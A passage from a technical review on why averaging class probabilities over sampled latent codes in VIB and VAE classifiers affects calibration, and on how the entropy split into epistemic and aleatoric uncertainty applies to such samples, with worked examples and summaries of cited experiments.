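This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Let Y be 1 for class 1 and 0 otherwise, let f(z) be the ideal classifier's probability of class 1 given code z, and let g(x) be the average of f over the codes of input x. If the encoder sees only the input, its noise is unrelated to the label once the input is fixed, so

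E[Y g(x)] = E[Y f(z)] = E[f(z)²]

The second step holds because f is calibrated. The mean of f² exceeds the mean of g² by V, the variance of f between codes for the same input, averaged over inputs. Therefore

E[(Y − g(x)) g(x)] = V

If g were calibrated, the left side would be zero. An ideal classifier's full average is therefore calibrated only if the sampled probabilities do not vary between codes for any input, except inputs with probability zero. With S codes, the right side becomes V(1 − 1/S), which is zero for one code and already eleven twelfths of V for 12 codes.

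In the example, the variance V is 0.0576, so averaging over codes gives a Brier score 2V, or 0.115, lower than using a single code. The same variance also makes the average underconfident.

The formula for the ideal classifier suggests where the caution comes from. As Alemi and colleagues showed, the encoder and the data fix the true label probabilities given a code:

p(y|z) = ∫ p(y|x′) p(x′|z) dx′

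The integral covers all inputs x′ that could have produced the code z. Averaging p(y|z) over the codes of x therefore mixes in the labels of other inputs whose code distributions overlap with that of x. If those inputs have the same label probabilities as x, the mixing doesn't change the prediction. In the example, 32% of the prediction for image A comes from image B, which has the opposite label.

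### The same effect in ensembles

Statisticians had already found this problem when combining forecasts from different people or models. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) state in *Combining probability forecasts* that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) explain in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that one would ideally combine the information behind the forecasts. In one example, two forecasters each see a different Gaussian signal, and the event has probability Φ(signal 1 + signal 2). If both signals have variance 1 and both equal 1, each forecaster correctly states 0.76 from their own signal. Someone who saw both signals would state 0.98, but the average of the two forecasts is only 0.76.

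The effect also appears in deep ensembles, which average the predictions of the same network trained several times from different random starting weights. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) defined a score for two classes, the average of (Y − p)² − p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability of class 1. It is zero for a calibrated forecast and negative for an underconfident one. They proved that averaging forecasts lowers this score by an amount that grows with the disagreement between them. In the two-image example, the score is 0 for one sampled code and −0.115 for the average, a drop of exactly 2V.

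They also measured the effect in Monte Carlo dropout and in a method that samples a single network's weights. They trained the networks with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. With dropout on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the expected calibration error was 4.92% for individual predictions and 9.05% for the average of 20. When the individual networks were overconfident, averaging could improve calibration instead.

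Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, give another reason why averaging lowers confidence. Each network gives its own top class at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's top class. The ensemble's confidence therefore cannot exceed the mean confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever their top classes differ, barring ties. If the ensemble is more accurate than its members, as it often is, its confidence should be higher than theirs, but averaging lowers it.

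*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that deep ensembles consistently outperform approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks, but that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual networks are calibrated. This fits the idea that part of the benefit comes from correcting overconfidence. Sampled codes could also correct overconfidence, though their spread comes from a different source than an ensemble's and may be much smaller.

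### When the average is exactly right

In a generative model, averaging over codes can follow directly from the rules of probability. For any joint distribution of input, code and label,

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x,z) p(z|x) dz

If the label depends on the input only through the code, p(y|x,z) equals p(y|z), and

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|z) p(z|x) dz

Averaging class probabilities over the latent codes gives the predictive integral. This is the exact probability of the label under the assumed model, so it is calibrated if the model is correct.

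In the two-image example, the average becomes calibrated if the noise comes from the handwriting. Suppose a writer intends a 4 (code a) or a 9 (code b) with equal probability, so the code determines the label. The handwriting then produces the wrong image with probability 0.2. Given image A, the probability of code a is 0.8 by Bayes' rule, the same as the encoder assigned before. But now only 80% of the A images are 4s.

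| Forecast | Encoder adds the noise | Handwriting adds the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled code | States 0.8, correct 80% of the time | States 1, correct 68% of the time |
| Average over all codes | States 0.68, correct 100% of the time | States 0.8, correct 80% of the time |

Each image has the same distribution of codes in both columns, so the latent width alone does not determine whether averaging is calibrated. Calibration also depends on whether the spread represents a real unknown that affects the label.

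*On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) distinguishes the two assumptions behind these columns. Under the original information bottleneck's assumption, the code adds no information about the label once the input is known. Under the assumption implied by the deep version's classifier, the input adds none once the code is known. Only the second assumption justifies the predictive integral, and it is false in the first version of the example because image A is a 4 whichever code the encoder draws.

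Even with a correct generative model, the p(y|z) in the integral has to be the right one. The two-stage M1 method trains its classifier on codes drawn from the encoder distribution, which are only guesses at the codes that produced the images. In the handwriting example, a sampled code matches the writer's intention 68% of the time, so an ideal classifier trained on such codes gives the matching label a probability of 0.68 instead of 1. Averaging then gives

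0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.61

The correct probability is 0.8. The procedure counts uncertainty about the code twice, when training the classifier and when averaging its predictions. Training on the log of the averaged probability avoids this here, because the best classifier then gives probabilities of 1 and 0, and their average over the sampled codes is 0.8.

### Using an approximate posterior

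A VAE user samples from q(z|x) in place of the exact posterior p(z|x). If p(y|z) is correct, the resulting error in the probability of class y is

∫ [q(z|x) − p(z|x)] p(y|z) dz

Since p(y|z) lies between 0 and 1, the absolute error is at most the total variation distance, which is half the integral of |q − p|. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance in turn:

|error| ≤ √(KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)) / 2)

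The divergence, measured in nats, equals the gap between log p(x) and the ELBO. A divergence of 0.005 guarantees an error of at most 0.05, but at 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Cremer and colleagues found approximation and amortisation gaps on MNIST that add up to 2.7 nats on average, so the bound is useless for a typical digit in their model.

The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. For the posterior with two coordinates and a correlation of 0.9, the best factorised Gaussian has a divergence of 0.83 nats, so the bound is 0.64. If the logit is 2 + z₁ + z₂ and both distributions are centred at zero, the probit approximation gives a class probability of 0.78 for the exact posterior and 0.87 for the factorised one. If the logit is 2 + z₁ − z₂, both probabilities are 0.87. The factorised Gaussian therefore causes an error of 0.09 for the first classifier and less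 than 0.01 for the second.

An approximate posterior can also cause errors by sampling codes where the exact posterior has almost no probability. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) illustrates this with a network that has two uncertain weights. The exact posterior was skewed, but the symmetric Gaussian approximation extended beyond it, and some weights sampled there gave extremely wrong predictions. Replacing the network with a linear approximation around its best weights largely corrected the averaged predictions. A Gaussian over codes could fail in the same way if the classifier's output changes sharply just outside the exact posterior.

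Importance weighting can correct for the difference between q(z|x) and the exact posterior. It averages the class probabilities with the weights used in the importance-weighted autoencoder, p(x|z)p(z)/q(z|x). If q(z|x) adequately covers the exact posterior, the result converges to the average over that posterior as the number of samples grows. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method to correct decisions based on an approximate posterior over model parameters.

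Importance weighting can fail badly for images. *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Boyeau and colleagues, 2020) tested a model combining M1 and M2 that had to classify the digits 0 to 8 and leave any 9 unclassified. Ordinary averages over the approximate posterior classified 95% to 97% of the familiar digits correctly, but importance weighting reduced this to around 60%. A diagnostic had indicated that the encoder distribution matched the true posterior too poorly for the weights to be reliable.

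Lopez and colleagues also found that the standard VAE was overconfident in its class probabilities, which made it worse at rejecting 9s. It scored 0.35, where 1 is perfect, while a model trained with an importance-weighted objective scored 0.45. They attribute the overconfidence to the direction of the KL divergence, since minimising KL(q ‖ p) can concentrate q on one plausible class and give almost no probability to the others.

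### Exact inference in a wrong model

Even a perfect approximation to the posterior does not guarantee calibration. In the handwriting example, suppose the model assumes that writers produce the wrong image 20% of the time, but the true rate is 5%. Exact inference then gives a probability of 0.8 to a label that is correct 95% of the time. If the true rate is 40%, the same 0.8 is overconfident, since the label is correct only 60% of the time. Fixing a VAE's pixel noise variance at 1 is a similar assumption.

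More data may not improve predictions when the model cannot represent the true distribution. Morningstar and colleagues used a single Gaussian, with an unknown mean and a standard deviation fixed at 1, to model data from a mixture of two widely separated Gaussians. The Bayesian predictions had a KL divergence from the true distribution of 9.6 bits with five observations and 10.0 bits with unlimited data. As data accumulated, the posterior narrowed around the best single mean, but no single Gaussian of that width could describe both groups.

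Their multi-draw objective reduced the divergence to 0.38 bits using the same five observations. It produced a distribution over means wide enough to cover both groups. This improved the predictions, but the distribution no longer had its usual interpretation as uncertainty about one correct mean.

Lopez and colleagues found a related problem in simulated gene-expression data, where they knew the right answers. They used each model to estimate what share of its reported differences between cell types was false. The standard VAE's estimates had more than ten times the error of those from models trained with other objectives. Even a computationally intensive sampling method that approximated the VAE's posterior more closely didn't make the estimates usable, which suggests that much of the error came from the learned model.

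### Why a VIB classifier has no posterior to match

The encoder in a variational information bottleneck (VIB) model defines the distribution over codes rather than approximating a posterior, so q(z|x) is exact whatever its width, and there is no approximation error to bound.

One can still define a posterior over codes after seeing the label. If the averaged probability p(y|x) is taken as the model's prediction, Bayes' rule gives

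p(z|x,y) = q(z|x) p(y|z) / p(y|x)

The gap in Jensen's inequality then equals KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x,y)). In the example where the encoder adds the noise, the gap is 0.50 − 0.39, or about 0.11 nats. But p(z|x,y) depends on the label, which is unknown at prediction time, so it cannot be used as a better distribution for averaging.

In a VIB classifier, p(y|z) is the part that can be wrong in the ordinary statistical sense, because it may not match the label frequencies for each code. In the two-image example it does match them, and the encoder's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are exact by definition, but the averaged probability is still 0.68 for a label that is always correct. Better inference cannot fix this, but a less noisy encoder or a correction fitted to the averaged probabilities could.

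## What does disagreement between samples measure?

Averaging class probabilities discards the differences between samples. Suppose every sampled code for one digit gives "4" a probability of 0.5, while for a second digit, half the codes give "4" a probability of 0 and half give it 1. The average is 0.5 for both digits, but the samples disagree only for the second.

Disagreement between samples is a reasonable sign of epistemic uncertainty (the kind more data could reduce) if the samples are rival hypotheses about how images relate to labels, because more data could rule some of them out. Latent codes sampled from one trained encoder are not such hypotheses, but users often still attribute their disagreement to epistemic uncertainty and not to ambiguity in the digit itself (aleatoric uncertainty).

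### Splitting the entropy

Let p_s be the class probabilities from sample s, p̄ their average over S samples, and H the entropy. Then

H(p̄) = (1/S) Σ_s H(p_s) + (1/S) Σ_s KL(p_s ‖ p̄)

The first term on the right is the mean entropy of the individual predictions. The second is the mutual information between the label and the sample, which is how much learning which sample was right would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. The table gives both in bits for the two digits above and for two sets of samples that average 0.6.

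| Sampled probabilities of "4" | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 0.61, 0.60, 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.0002 |

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the usual interpretation. Fixing one hypothesis essentially removes the epistemic uncertainty, so the remaining entropy is aleatoric. Because the correct hypothesis is unknown, one averages this entropy over all hypotheses, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. The algebra holds for any set of samples, but this interpretation requires the samples to be hypotheses.

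### When the difference changes a decision

The spread doesn't affect the expected payoff of a single bet, because that payoff is linear in the class probabilities and so depends only on their average. For example, a ticket that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the digit is a 4 has an expected profit of 0.05 for either of the first two digits.

The spread between samples can matter when several bets depend on the same unknown. Suppose a classifier is given digits in an unfamiliar handwriting style, where one shape is either always a 4 or always a 9, and it has no evidence about which. Ten bets that such digits are 4s will all win or all lose, so the chance of losing all ten is one half. If each digit were independently ambiguous, that chance would be about one in a thousand.

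The source of the uncertainty also matters when someone can gather information. Suppose an error costs 1 and a handwriting expert charges 0.2. For the unfamiliar style, consulting the expert lowers the expected cost from 0.5 to 0.2. For a shape that writers use equally often for 4s and 9s, the expert can't help, so consulting one raises the expected cost to 0.7. If abstaining has a fixed cost, the average probability is enough to decide whether to abstain, but if it means passing the digit to a human reader, the decision depends on whether that reader is likely to know more.

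Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, measured the benefit for choosing training data. Their network predicts a number and has two sources of randomness, its weights and a latent input z. In each of 150 rounds, they requested new data either where the total entropy was highest or where the mutual information between the target and the weights was highest. These are the log-likelihoods on test data, where higher is better:

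| Task | Chosen by total entropy | Chosen by mutual information with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that varies with the input | −1.92 | −1.79 |
| Two possible outcomes for each input | −2.06 | −2.04 |
| Simulated motion with both kinds of noise | 0.57 | 1.18 |

Total entropy was misleading in the first task because it was high wherever the data were noisy, including places with plenty of data. In the second task, total entropy and disagreement between samples rose in the same places, so it made little difference which one was used.

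### Limits of the standard deviation

Many users summarise disagreement by the standard deviation of one class's probability. If that probability has mean m, its standard deviation cannot exceed √(m(1−m)), because p² ≤ p for any p between 0 and 1. The limit is 0.5 when m = 0.5, 0.3 when m = 0.9 and about 0.1 when m = 0.99. A standard deviation of 0.09 is therefore small when m = 0.5 but close to the maximum when m = 0.99.

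In the simplified VIB classifier, the spread is about √(βp(1−p)), where β is the KL weight. Dividing it by its maximum, √(p(1−p)), gives about √β for every input, so the ratio can't be used to compare inputs. With β = 0.01, every digit has about a tenth of its maximum spread.

With more than two classes, the standard deviation of one class's probability also doesn't show which other class becomes more likely when that one becomes less likely. Suppose the probability of "4" is 0.8 in half the samples and 0.4 in the rest. If "9" has all the remaining probability, it is the most likely class in half the samples. If the other nine digits share the remainder equally, "4" is the most likely class in every sample. The covariance between the probabilities of "4" and "9" distinguishes these cases. It is −0.04 in the first and about −0.004 in the second.

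Hagen, Pazdernik and colleagues (2022), in *DBCal*, make this objection with a score that has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.46, which is possible for a raw score but not for a probability. They also point out that the spread is computed without using the true labels. Swapping the class labels after training would make the predictions wrong without changing how much the samples disagree. In their tests of a network that labels the pixels of micrographs, with spread from Monte Carlo dropout, only 46.7% of predictions fell within one standard deviation of the true value, compared with the 68% expected if errors were normally distributed.

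### Competing readings of latent noise

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) treats this kind of noise as aleatoric. Its network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each logit, samples the logits, applies the softmax to each sample and averages the results. Training maximises the log of the averaged probability. This amounts to a latent-code classifier whose code is the vector of logits, trained without a KL term. The paper interprets the learned standard deviation as noise in the observations and uses a separate distribution over the weights for epistemic uncertainty.

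Labels alone cannot establish what disagreement between samples measures. With two classes, a logit with mean 2 and variance 4 gives an average probability of 0.78, and so does a fixed logit of 1.25. Both have the same loss whichever label is correct. If the network can set the mean and variance freely for each input, the training data don't determine how much of the uncertainty in its predictions should come from sampling.

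Depeweg and colleagues give the latent variable a more concrete role. It stands for unobserved features that affect the outcome. In their second task, the target is 10 sin x or 10 cos x with equal probability, plus noise, and z can represent which of the two applies. At prediction time they draw z from its prior, since they have no other evidence about it. They count this randomness as aleatoric and only the randomness of the weights W as epistemic. The full split has three parts:

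H(y) = E[H(y|W,z)] + I(y;z|W) + I(y;W)

Suppose a classifier has two equally likely settings of its weights. Two codes give "4" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 under the first setting, and 0.5 and 0.1 under the second. The total entropy of 1 bit splits into 0.73 for the individual predictions, 0.15 for the codes and 0.12 for the weights. Depeweg and colleagues would call the first two parts, 0.88 bits together, aleatoric. Someone who samples only codes, applies the two-part formula and labels the mutual information "epistemic" is applying that label to the 0.15 bits for the codes, which are part of this aleatoric total.

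The two readings have different implications for repeated labels of the same image. Suppose half the samples give "4" a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0, and the image is labeled separately many times. If the samples are rival hypotheses, only one is right, so either all the labels will be 4s or none will. If nature draws a new code for each label, about half will be 4s. A single label for the image can't distinguish the readings, because the probability of a 4 is 0.5 under both.

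Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Dense Uncertainty Estimation via an Ensemble-based Conditional Latent Variable Model*, argue that latent variables can also be a source of epistemic uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues draw z from a distribution that does not depend on the input. Zhang and colleagues reason that a network that computes this distribution from the input has learned part of the relation between inputs and labels, so z also reflects the model's limited knowledge. But an encoder that has learned from too little data can output a narrow distribution in the wrong place. Sampling from it would not reveal the mistake, but retraining the encoder on different data might.

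Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the latent variable. They trained networks to find camouflaged objects in photographs, and on one test set their full method reduced the calibration error from 0.066 to 0.044. That method combined a latent variable with five copies of the final layer and an additional training loss. A VAE-based version without the copies or the additional loss had an error of 0.065.

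Other work describes quantities as epistemic when they measure something else. Yu, Cristea and colleagues, in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification for Multilabel Text Classification*, replace Monte Carlo dropout with a conditional VAE and report that it is 13 to 45 times faster. At test time they compute the entropy of the prediction from the most probable code. With only one code there is no disagreement, so the mutual information is zero. Mendonça, Mostafa and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Autoencoder Kernel Interpretation and Selection for Classification*, call the variation between repeated predictions epistemic. Their classifier samples its weights and also receives sampled VAE codes, so the variation can come from either source. Holding the code fixed and resampling only the weights would separate the two.

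Alemi and colleagues based the phrase "effective ensemble" on an analogy with ensembles of whole networks, which are often well calibrated. The analogy is loose because separately trained networks can disagree when the training data are consistent with several different functions, while sampled codes all come from the same encoder and pass through the same classifier. If the encoder confidently mistakes a 9 for a 4, the classifier is likely to label every sampled code a 4.

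The entropy split can be misleading, as the example with two images and noisy codes shows. Image A led to code a with probability 0.8 and code b with probability 0.2, and the noise came from either the encoder or the handwriting. Entropies are in bits.

| Source of the noise | Mean entropy | Mutual information | Actual uncertainty about the label, given the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0 |
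| Handwriting | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72, all aleatoric |

When the encoder adds the noise, the split shows both kinds of uncertainty even though the label is certain. When the noise comes from the handwriting, the total uncertainty is right, but people usually interpret all of it as ignorance, even though the model gives the exact probability.

### What shrinks with more data?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as relevant data accumulate. The linear VAE, x = wz + noise, provides a simple test. With w = 2 and a noise variance of 1, the latent variance of any input is 0.2, regardless of the number of training examples n. If w is instead unknown but positive, and the modeller estimates it from the variance of the observed inputs, the estimate has a variance of about 3.1/n for large n.

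| Training examples | Latent variance of one input | Variance of the estimate of w |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.000003 |

In a real VAE, more training data also improves the decoder, which can change the width of an image's latent distribution. But once the decoder has converged, more training images provide no further information about that image's latent code.

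The training objectives explain the difference. A VIB classifier incurs a KL cost for every input's code distribution. A model with random weights incurs only one KL cost for the whole data set, so its share per example is 1/N for N examples. If the loss has an average curvature h, the latent variance is about β/(β + h), as in the earlier approximation. With a standard Gaussian prior over the weights, replacing β with 1/N gives

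weight variance = 1/(1 + Nh)

With h = 1 and a KL weight β of 0.01, the latent variance is 0.0099, the same as the weight variance after 100 examples. After 10,000 examples, the weight variance falls to 0.0001, but the latent variance stays at 0.0099 unless someone lowers β. The spread between samples from a VIB classifier therefore fails the shrinkage test for epistemic uncertainty.

### Sampling the weights

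Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a standard way to learn a distribution over weights. It gives each weight its own mean and standard deviation and applies the reparameterisation trick to the weights instead of the code. The KL term compares the weight distribution with a prior over weights. At prediction time, one draws several sets of weights, runs the network with each and averages the class probabilities. This takes more computation than sampling codes, because the whole network must run for each draw.

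If all the examples in a batch share the same draw, their gradient errors are correlated and don't average out well. The local reparameterisation trick avoids this by sampling each unit's input sum. If a unit receives activations a_i through independent Gaussian weights with means μ_i and standard deviations σ_i, the sum is Gaussian with

mean = Σ_i a_i μ_i and variance = Σ_i a_i² σ_i²

With activations 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and −0.1, and weight standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2, the weighted sum has mean 0.3 and variance 0.17. One can draw this sum separately for each example without drawing the weights. Mendonça and colleagues instead used flipout, which gives the examples in a batch different random perturbations of the weights.

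Like a latent code, a sum sampled this way is a Gaussian activation whose width depends on the input. The sum's width, however, comes from uncertainty about weights that all inputs share, and it shrinks as the data constrain those weights.

Disagreement between samples can also grow for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the observation noise has a variance of 1. After 99 training examples at x = (1, 0), the variance of w₁ is 0.01, but w₂ still has its prior variance because x₂ was 0 in every example. The prediction therefore has a variance of 0.01 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), even though the model was not specifically trained to be more uncertain at (0, 1).

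Large networks need rougher approximations. A full covariance matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries, so Bayes by Backprop normally treats the weights as independent. This assumption can distort the split between codes and weights. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) finds that a model with both kinds of randomness, trained this way, can reconstruct its training data well but give an inaccurate split. The paper's explanation is that different combinations of weights and codes can account for the same data. Depeweg and colleagues also found that ordinary variational inference produced splits unlike those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower and more accurate sampling method, so they minimised a different divergence.

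### The Laplacian autoencoder

Miani, Warburg and colleagues (2022) apply weight uncertainty to autoencoders in *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations*. To show a flaw in the VAE, they trained one on MNIST with a two-dimensional code and a decoder that predicts each pixel's variance. The predicted variance was lowest for codes far from the training data. A larger variance there would have improved the likelihood, but the variance network had not been trained in that region and extrapolated arbitrarily.

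Miani and colleagues conclude that uncertainty should perhaps be derived from the model rather than predicted by a network. They say the same problem affects encoder distributions, although they illustrate it with the decoder. Measurements by Catoni and colleagues support them, since a standard VAE gave unfamiliar images latent widths no larger than those it gave real digits.

An alternative to predicting a latent width is to place a Gaussian over the weights of the encoder and decoder, sample complete networks, and measure how much their codes and reconstructions vary. The Laplace approximation centres this Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its covariance from the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves steeply, the data constrain the weights and the Gaussian is narrow.

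Fitting this Gaussian after ordinary training gave good average reconstructions but poor individual networks. Miani and colleagues therefore updated it during training. At each step they sampled a network, moved the mean of the weights along the gradient and revised the curvature estimate. The negative log-likelihood fell from 283 to 26, while the error of the average reconstruction fell only from 27.1 to 25.7. They had also tried Bayes by Backprop but found it too brittle to train.

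In one test, each model received only the lower half of a digit, which often fits more than one class. Each model filled in the missing pixels several times, and a separate classifier averaged its predictions over the completed images.

| Source of the completed images | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (classifier used directly) | 53% | 0.16 |
| VAE | 22% | 0.18 |
| Autoencoder with Monte Carlo dropout | 45% | 0.28 |
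| Five separately trained autoencoders | 53% | 0.12 |
| Laplacian autoencoder, updated during training | 53% | 0.12 |

The comparison with the VAE is weaker than it looks, because Miani and colleagues trained it with a KL weight of 0.001, which favours very narrow latent distributions. The dropout result also shows that random weights don't guarantee calibration. In a separate test, the dropout autoencoder's reconstructions varied more for familiar clothing than for unfamiliar digits. The quality of the weight distribution matters. Five ordinary autoencoders matched the Laplacian one, but this required training and storing five models.

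### Objections to the split

Even when the samples are genuine hypotheses, mutual information may be a poor measure of ignorance. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) compare two beliefs about the probability of a class. A uniform belief over all values from 0 to 1 usually represents complete ignorance, yet its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, with a mean entropy of 0.72 bits. A belief that the probability is either 0 or 1, each equally likely, has the maximum mutual information of 1 bit, although it rules out every value in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge.

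Mutual information is still useful for deciding whether it is worth learning the true probability to predict one label. For someone with the uniform belief, learning it would reduce uncertainty about the next label by 0.28 bits on average. Mutual information is less suitable for comparing a model's uncertainty about the true probability across inputs. For example, a uniform belief over an interval of width 0.4 has a mutual information of 0.04 bits when centred on 0.5 and 0.07 bits when centred on 0.2.

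Wimmer and colleagues' second objection is that the aleatoric term averages entropy over the model's current beliefs, so it can be far from the true value when those beliefs are poor. They trained ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations on growing shares of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In three of the four cases, the aleatoric estimate fell as the data grew, although the ambiguity of the images did not change. They also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before any training, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If they share a scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even when the labels are ambiguous.

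The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. Uncertainty rose with both a Laplace approximation and an ensemble. Almost all of the increase was epistemic with the Laplace approximation, but with the ensemble it was partly epistemic and partly aleatoric.

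The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what information someone could obtain. Wimmer and colleagues write that aleatoric uncertainty can arise when the input is not enough to explain the label. When they reduced the resolution of test images, the aleatoric estimate generally rose, but anyone with the original image could remove that uncertainty. In the linear VAE, a million other images leave the latent variance at 0.2, while a second image of the same object, with independent noise, lowers it to 0.11. The latent variance therefore counts as irreducible only if one cannot observe the same object again.

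## What have experiments with sampled classifiers found?

Classifiers trained on sampled codes are often better calibrated than ordinary networks, but the sampling at prediction time may not be the cause. Training adds noise to the codes and penalises the rate, and both can reduce overfitting. A comparison with an ordinary network therefore measures the combined effect of this training and of averaging predictions over sampled codes. Testing the same trained network with the mean code, with one sampled code, and with predictions averaged over many sampled codes would separate the two effects.

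The experiments closest to this design suggest that much of the improvement comes from changes in training, and that averaging over codes helps overconfident classifiers but makes underconfident ones worse.

### The FashionMNIST study

In 2018, Alemi and colleagues compared a VIB classifier with an ordinary network on FashionMNIST. The VIB classifier was 92.8% accurate and the ordinary network 92.9%. A plot of accuracy in 20 confidence bins showed that the ordinary network was overconfident and that the VIB classifier's accuracy was closer to its confidence.

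Entropy identified mistakes equally well in both networks, with AUROCs of 91.2% and 91.3%. Alemi and colleagues did not find this surprising, because if a network had a clear signal of its mistakes, training could use that signal to reduce them. They also examined the VIB classifier's most confident mistakes on the test set and judged that most of these images were arguably mislabelled. Wrong labels may therefore explain some of the apparent overconfidence on this data set.

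The study doesn't show that sampling improved calibration. Neither network had any regularisation apart from the bottleneck, so weight decay or dropout might have improved the ordinary network just as much. The final layers also differed. The ordinary network applied one softmax to 128 features, while the VIB classifier averaged five softmaxes for each three-dimensional code. Averaging softmaxes can lower confidence even with a single code. Alemi and colleagues did not report the VIB classifier's calibration at its mean code, which would have shown what sampling added.

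### One code against ten

Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, came closer to isolating the effect of sampling. They trained an ordinary image classifier, then froze the layers that extract features, replaced the final layers with new ones and trained only those on the same images. In the variational version, the new layers output a Gaussian over codes, and the training loss included a KL term. They sampled one code per image during training and averaged the class probabilities from several codes for prediction.

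The experiments tested each variational classifier with one sampled latent code and with ten, without changing its weights. These results on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, are averages over ten retrainings of the final layers.

| Code dimensions | Codes at prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 88.3% | 7.09% | 0.475 |
| 8 | 10 | 92.2% | 12.88% | 0.387 |
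| 32 | 1 | 91.1% | 1.52% | 0.373 |
| 32 | 10 | 92.5% | 1.68% | 0.280 |
| 128 | 1 | 91.9% | 2.82% | 0.326 |
| 128 | 10 | 92.6% | 1.27% | 0.262 |
| 512 | 1 | 92.2% | 3.15% | 0.293 |
| 512 | 10 | 92.6% | 2.26% | 0.257 |

With more sampled codes, log loss fell at every latent size, as Jensen's inequality predicts. Calibration error fell by more than half with 128 dimensions, but it nearly doubled with eight and rose from 5.83% to 23.12% with two. The paper's main text mentions only the 32-dimensional classifier as an exception to the rule that more codes improve calibration, but the full results show much larger exceptions at two and eight dimensions.

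A simple explanation is that averaging raises accuracy and lowers confidence in both classifiers. If the eight-dimensional classifier was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was its accuracy minus its ECE, or 81% with one code and 79% with ten. Its accuracy rose by four points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened. If the 128-dimensional classifier was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence fell from 94.7% to 93.9% as its accuracy rose from 91.9% to 92.6%, so the gap narrowed.

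The KL weight may explain why the small codes led to underconfidence. Jordahn and Olmos divided the KL term by the number of code dimensions, so its weight was 1/8 for the eight-dimensional code and 1/128 for the 128-dimensional one. A larger KL weight favours wider distributions, which makes the class probabilities vary more between codes. The number of dimensions also matters, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the KL weight.

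On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, sampling more codes made almost no difference. With 512 dimensions, going from one code to ten changed the ECE from 0.48% to 0.47% and the log loss from 0.219 to 0.220. If the probability of the true label had varied much between codes, averaging should have lowered the log loss noticeably, so the sampled codes must have given nearly identical predictions for most images.

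### How much came from retraining?

Jordahn and Olmos also retrained the final layers without sampling or a KL term. On CIFAR-10, the original network had an ECE of 5.88%. Ordinary retraining with a 128-dimensional final hidden layer lowered it to 2.18%, and the variational version with ten codes lowered it to 1.27%. Ordinary retraining achieved about 80% of the variational version's reduction.

Log loss was lower without sampling, at 0.248 after ordinary retraining compared with 0.262 for the variational classifier with ten codes. The variational classifier had the lower calibration error, but its probabilities were slightly worse overall by this proper score. On CIFAR-100, the best log loss was also lower without sampling, at 1.133 compared with 1.202.

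Jordahn and Olmos suggest that a network becomes overconfident when it pushes training images far from the decision boundaries, and that frozen features limit its ability to do this. Early stopping may also have helped. Without sampling, the new layers reached their best validation loss after an average of 1.2 passes through the training data, while the variational layers took about ten.

Training the whole variational network in one stage produced a smaller improvement. With a 32-dimensional code, the ECE was 6.74% for a network of the same design without sampling, 5.85% for the variational network with one sampled code, and 4.72% with ten. These figures come from a single training run, but the comparison between one code and ten again used the same weights.

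A smaller network had similar accuracy on training and test images, and its ECE was only 1.04% before any retraining. The variational version with 512 dimensions and ten codes was more accurate (76.0% versus 72.5%), but its ECE was higher, at 3.27%. This fits the idea that the method mainly corrects overconfidence in networks that overfit.

None of these comparisons includes the mean code. If the 128-dimensional variational classifier had an ECE near 1.27% at its mean code, noisy training would explain the result, but if that ECE was closer to 3%, averaging would explain it. The single-code results don't distinguish between these explanations, because one random code adds noise that the mean code doesn't have.

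### Variational training with one code per image

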